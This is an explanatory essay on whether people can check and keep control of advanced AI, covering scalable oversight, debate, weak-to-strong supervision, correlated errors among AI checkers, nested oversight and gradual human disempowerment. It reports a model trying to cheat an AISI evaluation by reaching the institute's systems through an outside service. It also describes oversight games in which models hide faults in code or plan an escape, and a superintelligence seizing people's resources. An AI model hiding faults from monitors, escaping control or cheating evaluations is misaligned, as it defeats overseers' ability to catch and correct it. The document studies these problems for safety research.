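A firm can know all this and still save money by not checking. Suppose an insurer's AI system settles a large batch of claims, and an expert could find any serious mistake in the batch for $40,000. Without the check, there is a 1% chance of a mistake that does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so the check is worth its price to society. But if the insurer has to pay only a fifth of the damage, its expected loss is $20,000, and it comes out $20,000 ahead on average by skipping the check. Checking would save the insurer money only if it had to pay more than 40% of the damage.

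Competition adds to the pressure. An insurer that skips the check can charge less, and customers who can't tell checked from unchecked work will choose the cheaper policy. An insurer that develops a better way of checking also pays the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit.

The economists measure the harmful output that results as

(1 − a) × (1 − v) × L,

where L is the amount of work AI systems do, v is the share of it that people can check, and a is alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1,000, v is 60% and a is 0.9, the harmful output is 40. If L grows tenfold and v falls to 30%, it rises to 700, even though alignment has not changed.

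### Where the next generation of checkers would come from

People gain much of the experience they need for checking by doing the work themselves. In the theory, the stock of experience, S, changes each year by

T + P − dS,

where T is the share of people's time that goes on routine work, P is the share they spend practising on simulations, and d is the fraction of experience that fades each year. The stock settles where the gains equal the losses, at (T + P) ÷ d. If T is 0.6, P is 0.1 and d is 5%, it settles at the equivalent of 14 years' experience.

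If machines then take over most of the routine work and T falls to 0.1, the stock slowly declines, to about ten years' worth of experience after a decade and eventually to four. At four years, the insurer in the example could check only work whose results appear within two years, compared with seven before. To keep the stock at 14 years, people would have to spend 60% of their time on practice that earns nothing.

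Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". It fits the finding that programmers learn less when an AI assistant writes their code. They also cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted workers. The study shows fewer beginners in some jobs, but it will take years to find out whether those jobs run short of experts.

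Practice on simulations could replace some of the lost experience, and AI should make simulations better and cheaper. But the economists argue that a machine could learn any task people could simulate perfectly. The work that most needs human checkers would therefore be the hardest to practise this way.

Experts who are already trained have a different problem, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". Suppose a forestry specialist corrects the pension system's valuations. Her corrections are useful today, but they are also training data, and a later version of the system may not need her. If she refuses to supply them, a rival specialist will probably do so instead, and she will lose the fee and eventually her job. Each specialist therefore has a reason to sell what she knows, even though they would all keep their work longer if none of them did.

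The pension agency might still gain from her corrections, because records of past mistakes and their outcomes can help people check later decisions faster. The same records could therefore make both automation and checking cheaper. The economists recommend building them up, but the theory doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### What the theory takes for granted

The paper does not measure either cost. Its authors chose the formulas to show how a gap could arise, and its graphs use illustrative numbers. Its conclusion that machines will do everything follows from ranking tasks on a difficulty scale that ends at 1 while letting K grow without limit. In the core version of the model, the wage and the checking budget stay fixed, and people do less routine work as machines learn to do more.

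Catalini and colleagues treat experts' pay inconsistently. In an extension, they suppose that pay rises faster than experience. For example, if an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each check costs 40% more. Under that formula, a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, but the missing junior loop depends on that loss making checking more expensive. Both could be true if the extension describes one expert's experience and the loop describes the number of experts, but the paper uses the same variable, S, for both.

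The most doubtful assumption is that human checking stays slow. People confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days because computers did most of the checking, so more computing power does help with some kinds of work. Firms can also have an expert check a random sample. If the expert finds no failures, the sample's size determines how high the failure rate could plausibly be. The total number of decisions the system made hardly matters, so sampling can keep pace with any volume of work.

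Sampling works less well for rare disasters, which it can easily miss. The expert must also be able to recognise a fault when she sees one. She could recognise a miscalculated pension but perhaps not a fault in a forestry sale, even if she had only a few sales to examine.

### Debate and weak supervisors

The obvious remedy is to have AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by letting firms pay for whichever is cheaper, a human check or an AI check whose cost falls as computing power grows. Firms would soon choose the AI check for nearly everything. That leaves the question of how people could use one AI system to supervise another when both are more capable than they are.

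Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people attempted difficult tasks with help from an unreliable AI assistant. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it, so an assistant that is often wrong can still be useful to someone who notices some of its mistakes.

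In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. Suppose one tells the official that the forestry sale protected future pensions and the other says it didn't. The hope is that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. If the case for the sale relies on a false figure for the timber stock, the opponent can point to that figure, and the official can look it up without reading the other 900 pages.

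The same idea can work on a 1,024-step argument that contains a mistake. The opponent picks the half that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds one step is left, which the official can check. The system that made the argument has to defend every step against an opponent that needs to find only one mistake.

This works only if somebody raises the point that matters. The two systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, or both might miss the mistake. One side may also be easier to argue for, whether or not it is true. And some disputes can't be settled by looking up a fact. If the two systems disagree about the price of timber in 2050, halving the argument leads only to a forecast that the official can't check.

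Weak-to-strong supervision relies on training instead of argument. A weaker supervisor labels examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels, hoping it will learn what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that the stronger model can become more accurate than its supervisor.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The stronger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1%. Their supervisors, smaller models but already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the stronger models reached 82.5%. Training on the correct answers would have taken them to 86.3%.

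The researchers looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the stronger model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the stronger model still got 71.9% of them right, so it had not simply copied the supervisor. It also gained more on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes.

That is encouraging for an agency whose officials know less than its AI system. But the researchers could measure success only because they had the correct answers. A model also learns a consistent error more easily than a random one. If the officials approved every sale that raised the reported balance, a model trained on their approvals might learn to raise that balance.

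### Four games between a supervisor and an evader

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fares as the difference in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and a supervisor tries to prevent it. They gave each model separate ratings as an evader and as a supervisor, using the Elo system from chess. If E is the evader's rating and G the supervisor's, the supervisor's chance of winning is

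1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E − G) ÷ 400)).

The supervisor has a 50% chance of success when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when the evader leads by 400 points. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimates assume that the supervisor can work through models of intermediate strength if that would improve its chances.

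| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so the figures are hard to compare.

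The trends are more hopeful than the success rates. In every game except Backdoor Code, models improved faster as supervisors than as evaders as their general ability rose. In Backdoor Code, the evaders improved faster, mainly because they more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. They got no better at concealing a working fault from the supervisor.

These were simple games, and the evaders were trying to win because the researchers had told them to. In Wargames, a model only described how it would escape, and another model decided whether the plan had worked. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how real supervision would go. But they show that results can differ greatly between kinds of checking, so a developer can't assume that a method that works on code will work on arguments.

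### Checkers that miss the same faults

An agency with an imperfect checker might add another. Suppose a system produces 1,000 faults, and checkers A and B each miss 10% of them. If B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 10 of the 100 faults that A missed, so together they miss 1% of the original faults. If B tends to miss the same faults as A, and misses 60 of those 100, together they miss 6%.

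The individual checkers in both pairs are equally good, but the pair whose errors overlap misses six times as many faults. Pairing A with a worse checker can therefore work better than pairing it with B. If checker C misses 30% of faults but its errors are independent of A's, A and C together miss 3%, half as many as A and B miss when their errors overlap.

There is good evidence that language models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set, with more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

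That 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas the example with checkers A and B concerned how often one misses what the other missed. But it suggests that models go wrong for shared reasons. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

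Using a different measure, Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Their measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. If the trend continues, the most capable models, which people will most want to use as checkers, will add the least to each other's checking.

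Similarity between models also biases their verdicts on each other. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' tests, one judge rated a small model from its own family at 71% and a larger model from another company at 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

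Both studies used older models and mostly questions with known answers, and neither tested models that were monitoring for misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in a simulated security exercise. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, but 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation.

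Catalini and colleagues build shared blind spots into their theory as a multiplier, k, on the speed at which alignment declines. With a steady human effort h, alignment settles at

h ÷ (h + k × r × g),

where g is the measurability gap and r is the normal rate of decline. Suppose h and g are both 0.2, r is 1 and people do all the checking, so that k is 1. Alignment settles at 50%. If AI checking cuts the gap to 0.05 but doubles k, alignment rises to 67%. If k is 8, it falls to 33%. The economists assume that k is large and warn that AI checking creates false confidence. The studies of correlated errors support a value above 1, but they don't show how far above, and AI checking does harm only if k grows by more than the gap shrinks.

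An agency could keep k down by choosing checkers that work differently instead of buying a copy of the same model. AISI, the British institute, describes an evaluation in which a model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's systems. The attempt set off a security alert. An alarm triggered by a forbidden connection doesn't depend on how convincing the model's reasons sound.

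Outside checkers also need access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full written reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Who checks the checker

If the pension agency can't tell whether its system is trustworthy, it seems no better able to judge the AI system that checks it. It could buy a third system to check the second, but then it would need a fourth to check the third. The chain seems either to end with a system that nobody has checked or to go on forever.

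The checking of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ended with small programs that people could read. Nobody can read the weights of a language model that monitors other models and see that it works, but people can test how well it does one narrow job. AISI tested an AI monitor that looks for cheating in AISI's evaluations. Researchers compared the monitor's results with cases of cheating that people had identified, and estimated how many it missed. They treat its counts as minimums.

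Suppose people find 200 cases of cheating and the monitor flags 160 of them. It has missed 20%, so if it flags 800 cases elsewhere, the true number may be about 1,000. The estimate will be too low if people and the monitor overlook the same cases. The pension agency could use the same method on two checkers at once. It could plant faults in copies of old decisions and count how many of the faults missed by one checker were caught by the other, which it needs for the calculation with A and B.

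A more ambitious reply is that people can build trust in stages. They begin with a weak model that they understand fairly well and have tested thoroughly, and use it to supervise a slightly stronger one. Once they trust the stronger model, they use it to supervise the next, so no model has to supervise one far beyond its own ability. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and work out when it would succeed.

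Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each stage. Adding stages makes each one easier but also means that more stages can fail. The table applies the paper's equations to two invented games, for a system 800 points stronger than the model people trust at the start.

| Stages | Supervisor beats an equally able evader 99% of the time | Supervisor beats an equally able evader half the time |
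|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |

A chain of AI systems, each checking the next, can therefore work if catching a fault is much easier than hiding one. In that case, five stages raise an even chance of success to a fairly good one. If hiding a fault is as easy as catching it, adding stages makes success less likely. Debate and similar methods are meant to give the supervisor an advantage in catching faults, and the trends in three of the four games suggest that this advantage can grow with ability.

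The calculation also assumes that the stages fail independently. If every model in the chain has learned from much the same text, a fault that the weakest one overlooks may pass through all five stages. Even a small, weak language model is opaque, so people would base their trust in it on tests of its behaviour and whatever they had learned about its internal computations.

Even a good chain has to work for every new system. Engels and colleagues point out that if each failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of having avoided one shrinks with every repetition. If the chain has an 88% chance of working for each new system, it would work for five in a row about 54% of the time. An agency that replaced its pension system every three years would reach its fifth replacement after fifteen years.

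## What people lose when institutions no longer need them

Suppose every check on the pension system succeeded, and each replacement AI system did exactly what the agency intended. The pensioners' welfare would still depend on what the agency wanted. It now has good reasons to want a fund that serves them. Contributors pay into the fund from their wages, vote for the government that appoints the agency's directors, and could strike if the government raided the fund. Some of those reasons would disappear if the economy no longer needed the contributors' work.

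In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this worry to society as a whole. They call an institution aligned if it produces roughly what people want, and argue that many small decisions to use AI, each sensible in its own context, could cause institutions to stop doing so. Their argument has four main premises.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
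2. AI could remove most of that need.
3. Votes and purchases alone might not hold institutions to people's interests.
4. A loss of influence in one part of society weakens people's position in the others.

Conclusion: people could lose their influence over all these institutions for good.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less and less say in decisions. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

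### What institutions need from people

A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her work. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so people's tastes guide most of what businesses produce. This system works without anyone having to plan it or care about the customer. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much the system protects them because they have never lived without it.

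States need people too. A government funded by taxes gains from healthy, educated taxpayers, and one that needs a large, motivated army has reason to give its soldiers' families political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. An automated police force would remove that risk and might also detect a protest before it began.

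Culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art, has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now also pass ideas on. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, later models learned from those posts, and models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

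Kulveit and colleagues claim that states' dependence on human work has limited how badly they treat people, because systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. They accept that states have seized property and committed genocide despite this dependence. Plantation slavery suggests that their premise should be narrower. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers but treated them with great cruelty, and used violence to stop them from withholding their work. Being needed therefore seems to give people power only if they can withhold what others need. People in a post-labour economy would not have this power, because no one would need their work.

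Rich democracies also support millions of people who do no paid work, including children, pensioners and people who are too ill for a job. No employer needs a man of 85, yet the imagined country pays him every month. He paid into the fund for forty years, though, and his daughter, who works and votes, expects the same treatment when she is old. Such support shows that people don't have to be useful to be looked after. But these countries still need most adults to work, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if they needed hardly anyone.

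### What research on oil states supports

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. They look for evidence in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Such a government has less reason to build schools, and Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the state would gain little by paying for one.

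The best-supported finding is that oil helps authoritarian governments last, which Ross (2015) concludes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* after reviewing hundreds of studies. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross points out that companies explore less in badly governed countries, which would tend to hide a resource curse, although bad government could in theory cause oil dependence.

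Some studies find that oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no such benefit, and a few find that the effect depends on how rich the country is and how strong its institutions are. Nearly all the research is observational, since researchers can't assign oil to countries at random.

Smith and Waldner are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that the political resource curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They report that it disappears from their results once they correct for how the small Gulf states came to survive as separate countries. Latin America's oil producers became democracies, and in some places oil may have helped new democracies last.

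Dictatorships with similar incomes from natural resources have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt build welfare states. If they are right, people whose work a government doesn't need can still win benefits by threatening to revolt, at least until the government can police them without human officers.

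Norway is the best counterexample to the resource curse. It takes about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its public investment fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can overcome the curse, but that they are hard to build after the wealth arrives.

The research therefore supports the comparison only in part. It shows that revenue from sources other than the public helps rulers who are already unaccountable to stay that way, but not that such revenue would turn a healthy democracy into a dictatorship. Oil states are also a milder case than the one Drago and Laine fear, because they still need people as soldiers, officials and oil workers, and because oil runs out.

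*Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the token, concludes that governments must pass such taxes soon, while they still have a reason to. It overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Even if the tax passed, a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it or keep the proceeds, and the more it collected, the more it would resemble a state funded by oil.

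### Votes and lawsuits that nobody can aim

People whose work is no longer needed could still vote, go to court and choose what to buy, but all of these require them to know roughly what is happening to them. A pensioner whose payments fall by a tenth might blame the markets, the minister, the agency or the AI system. Unless she can find out which is responsible, she doesn't know whom to sue or vote against. She might need a right to an explanation or an audit before she could use her other rights.

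Elections can work well even if individual voters know very little. Suppose 10,001 people vote on whether a pension reform is good for them, and each independently has a 51% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the reform is so opaque that each voter's chance is 50%, the majority does no better than a coin toss. If everyone takes the advice of the same AI system, the majority is right exactly as often as that system, no matter how many people vote.

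Politicians could also struggle to understand the laws they pass. Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which ministers still sign the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. A committee reviewing the new laws may need more AI to follow them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking two warning signs, the complexity of legislation and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

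People would notice if their pensions stopped, but they might not notice losing influence while their incomes were rising. Suppose a pension fund could afford to raise pensions by 4% a year, but a policy that nobody outside the agency understands holds the increase to 2%. After fifteen years, a pension of $1,000 a month has grown to $1,346 instead of $1,801. The pensioner has had a rise every year and sees nothing to complain about. To see the loss, she would have to know what the fund could have paid, and only the AI system can calculate that.

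AI might also solve the problem it creates. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests and work fast enough to keep up with other systems. A delegate could read every new regulation overnight and tell the pensioner which two would cost her money. But she would have to establish that the delegate was working for her, which is the same problem as establishing the pension system's goals.

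Even a perfect delegate would give the person it represents information and skill, but not power. A trade union's negotiator gets results because the members can stop work. If they had nothing to withhold, even a brilliant negotiator could only make requests. Delegates would help most where people still had votes that counted and courts that enforced judgments, because delegates could show people how to use both.

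### Living on capital

If every citizen instead held shares in the companies that ran the AI systems, they would have an income without wages and could vote as shareholders. This would avoid some of the danger of living on state benefits, which a government can cut.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal arrangement in which AI systems run companies that people own. In reply to the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment, it points out that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case. It also predicts that an owner would not willingly let a company's assets serve the private goals of the AI that runs it, but this is reassuring only if the owner can tell when that is happening.

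Owners can also lose influence while growing richer. Suppose a family spends part of what its shares earn, so that its wealth grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 48 years the family is four times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by about 96%. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. A family could reinvest more, but it would also have to pick the right investments in an economy it didn't understand.

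The pensioners in the imagined country already live on capital, since the fund owns bonds, shares and, until March, forests on their behalf. They have a legal claim to the proceeds, but an opaque system decides what to do with the assets, and the claim is only as reliable as the courts that enforce it. Ownership is still better than having nothing. It protects people most if they hold the assets directly, can sell them, and live in a country whose government has other reasons to respect property.

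### How one loss leads to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can harm people as well as protect them. People could try to control AI companies by electing a government that taxes them, but companies can also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies that replaced workers would have more money to spend this way, and the workers would have less with which to oppose them.

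Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would no longer depend on employers but would depend much more on the state. The state could pressure them by threatening to stop the payments, and it would no longer need their taxes. If the state regulated AI-made propaganda to protect voters, it would gain more control over what voters heard.

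The losses could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If the people in those teams let the assistants' values shape the work, and the teams are more efficient, work that reflects nobody's considered values could spread because it is cheaper.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. A belief about the future can also change it, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict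 before the technology arrives.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or certain. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim it is inevitable and say people can still intervene, though they warn that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. But people could lose the means to oppose it. Workers, for example, can strike only while employers still need them, so they would have to notice the danger before they lose their jobs. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, and weaker if opaque AI systems keep people from seeing the loss until it is nearly complete.

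### Bargaining with a stronger system

Even a powerful system that did not care about people might treat them tolerably if it wanted what they produced. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) analyzes when this would happen. In the paper's example, a system wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft and would lose less by doing so than from the theft itself, the system trades with them. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to the territory of a system that takes less.

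If people can't leave either, the system can seize all their zinc or tax them every year. Let S be what it gets in the first year by seizing everything, s what it gets in each later year from people who now have little reason to produce, and T its yearly income from a tax. Let δ be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. It does at least as well by taxing if

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ),

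which is the same as

δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the system prefers to tax as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. If it values next year's zinc nine-tenths as much, taxing is worth 400 in total and seizure is worth 190. Thompson expects such a system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

He then supposes that the system has only one chance to take the zinc. People can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until the system pays them in advance, and a patient enough system will pay. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient.

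The result depends on the assumption that T is greater than s, meaning that taxing people brings in more each year than the system could get after seizing everything. That may be false if the system can use people's land and power stations itself. Suppose it could produce 50 units of zinc a year that way. Seizure would then bring in 100 units in the first year and 50 in every later year. This is more than the tax in every year, so even a patient system would gain more by seizing everything.

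Thompson answers that a system might leave zinc to people because it had better uses for its computing power. Human work keeps some value in Restrepo's model for the same reason. But people also use land, food and energy, and their work might be worth less than what they use. Thompson briefly considers a system that needs nothing from people, and suggests that they could pay it to do less harm. They would then need something else that it would accept as payment.

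His model is still useful because it also applies to human rulers, and he borrows part of it from economists' theories of autocracy. Even a patient autocrat has much less reason to let his subjects prosper if his revenue comes from AI rather than from taxing them.

### A different goal for the economy

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) traces the main danger to what people ask AI systems to do. The paper belongs to post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop treating growth as a goal. It argues that AI developed to serve endless growth might pursue growth at people's expense. It proposes that systems satisfice instead, meaning that they meet several requirements at once without pushing any to an extreme. For the pension fund, this might mean paying every pension, keeping contributions below a ceiling and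 holding a minimum reserve, without trying to earn the highest possible return.

A limited goal might make some disasters less likely, but O'Neill and colleagues offer no test of this. The agency would still have to find out whether the trained system had that goal or only appeared to have it.

Their proposals on ownership address people's leverage more directly. They argue that redistributing income isn't enough, because it doesn't change who holds wealth and the power that comes with it. They would turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, govern AI as a resource that belongs to everyone, and favour AI tools over systems that act by themselves. People who owned and directed the laboratories would have some control over AI even if nobody needed their work.

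They also prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income, which they fear would leave people without a purpose. In their analysis of 417 occupations, the jobs that looked easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be less satisfying than others, but this pattern is gone in estimates from 2023 and may have reversed. Guaranteed jobs could give people an income, the company of others and a reason to get up. They would restore the power to strike only if somebody needed the work, which would be true of nursing but not of a scheme that existed to keep people busy.

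Nearly all these remedies have a timing problem. Voters who still have leverage could nationalise a laboratory or limit data centres' energy use, but they would give up some growth, and countries that didn't do so might overtake theirs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to work mainly as a stopgap, and only with international agreement.

### The pension fund with and without leverage

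Two versions of the imagined country can have the same pension system, with the same weights and fifteen-year record of paying on time. In both, the minister secretly orders the fund to put $10 billion into government bonds that pay 2% a year, when equally safe bonds pay 5%. The system carries out the order perfectly, and the pensioners lose $300 million a year.

| | People have leverage | People have none |
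|---|---|---|
| **Source of the fund's money** | Contributions from wages | A tax on three computing companies |
| **Effect of a strike** | Ports and hospitals stop | Nothing stops |
| **Power to tax** | Parliament can tax the companies more to repay the loss | The companies can block any tax they dislike |
| **Replacing the manager** | The agency has practised analysts and a second supplier | The agency has no staff who could do the work and no other supplier |

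In the country where people have leverage, an analyst notices the cheap bonds during the week each year when staff run part of the fund themselves. The unions threaten a strike by workers as well as pensioners, and the minister withdraws the order. In the country where people have no leverage, a journalist obtains the order and publishes it in full. Everyone knows what the minister did, but he waits for them to lose interest. They can still vote against him, but his opponents also need money from the same three companies to govern.

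Without the analyst, the country with leverage would also have let the order stand, because nobody would have known there was a reason to strike. People may therefore fail to use the power they have because a system is opaque, and making it transparent does little once they have lost that power. People who can't see that a policy is reducing their influence may also let it continue until they can no longer reverse it.

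The people without leverage might regain it, for example by founding a publicly owned rival to the three companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It adds that dependence doesn't have to lead to disempowerment. Pensioners could depend on an AI system for every payment and remain powerful citizens, as long as they could change who ran it and for whose benefit.

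The argument depends most on the premise that votes, purchases and property would not protect people once institutions stopped needing them. Someone could accept that AI will do nearly all the work, and that institutions have served people partly out of need, and still expect courts and elections to work as before. If courts and elections did still work, people could use them to regain influence they had lost elsewhere, and losses in one part of society would be much less likely to spread.

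The evidence on this premise is thin. Research on oil income disagrees about its effects in established democracies, the case that matters most here. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from people's work, but its government still taxes its people and needs them to staff its hospitals, courts and army. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy without needing its people's taxes or work.

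## What people are owed by systems that cannot explain themselves

Suppose the imagined country keeps its courts and elections, and its pension system pursues exactly the goal the agency gave it. The system raises a bookkeeper's contributions from 9% to 11% of her wages. When she phones the agency, an official reads out the system's explanation but admits that nobody can tell whether it gives the real reason. He adds that the fund has paid every pension on time for fifteen years.

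He is right about the fund. But the bookkeeper still doesn't know whether the agency made a mistake about her, or whether she can do anything to get her old rate back.

### Systems that did what their operators wanted

A system can wrong people even when it works as its operator intended. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits and send out debt notices. The algorithm averaged a person's annual income across every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If she had claimed benefits she was entitled to while out of work, the algorithm could calculate that she owed some of the money back. This error could affect many people with seasonal or insecure work.

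The algorithm did the calculation the government had chosen, so making it follow the government's wishes more closely would not have helped.

In 2009, Washington, D.C., began scoring its teachers with a complex, proprietary model and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, one of their colleagues, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

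The pension agency could cause similar trouble. Suppose it wants to keep the fund solvent at the lowest cost to the treasury, and the system achieves this by charging more to people who seldom appeal. The system would pass a test of whether it serves the agency's goal. Publishing the agency's instructions might not help, because the higher charges would not be in them. The public might reject the policy at once if anyone described it to them.

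### Danaher's argument about legitimacy

Even people who approved of the agency's goal might object to a government whose procedures they could not follow. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, develops this objection. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He doesn't mean that machines have seized power. He also sets aside the usual worries about privacy and argues from opacity:

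1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes it harder for people to do either.

Conclusion: growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here means whatever gives a public body the right to make people obey. Danaher thinks it depends on both results and procedure, and that people sometimes have to trade one against the other. He points out that if only results mattered, a court might be entitled to treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty led to more accurate verdicts. If only procedure mattered, a process that treated everyone with respect could be legitimate even if it clearly led to bad decisions.

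His argument applies more directly to the pension system's decision about the bookkeeper's contribution rate than to its decision to sell a forest. The law forces her to contribute, so she can demand a justification for her rate. The sale doesn't force anyone to do anything, though it may affect what workers pay later.

Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision when a state uses its power over them, though he doesn't expect them to follow every computation. They need to know more than the workers in the Amazon warehouses he describes, where software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. Those workers know what the arrangement is for, but they couldn't keep track of it themselves and need the software to find anything.

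Danaher doubts that having a person review each decision would be enough. If the reviewer can't interpret the system, the review achieves little. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to take their word for it, and experts end up ruling instead of algorithms. He is also doubtful about giving every citizen an AI assistant. He notes that in chess teams that combined a person with a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine.

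He doesn't argue that governments should give up their algorithms. These systems may catch more tax evaders than officials can, and careful designers may be able to make them less biased. He doesn't think any single remedy removes the threat, though a combination might.

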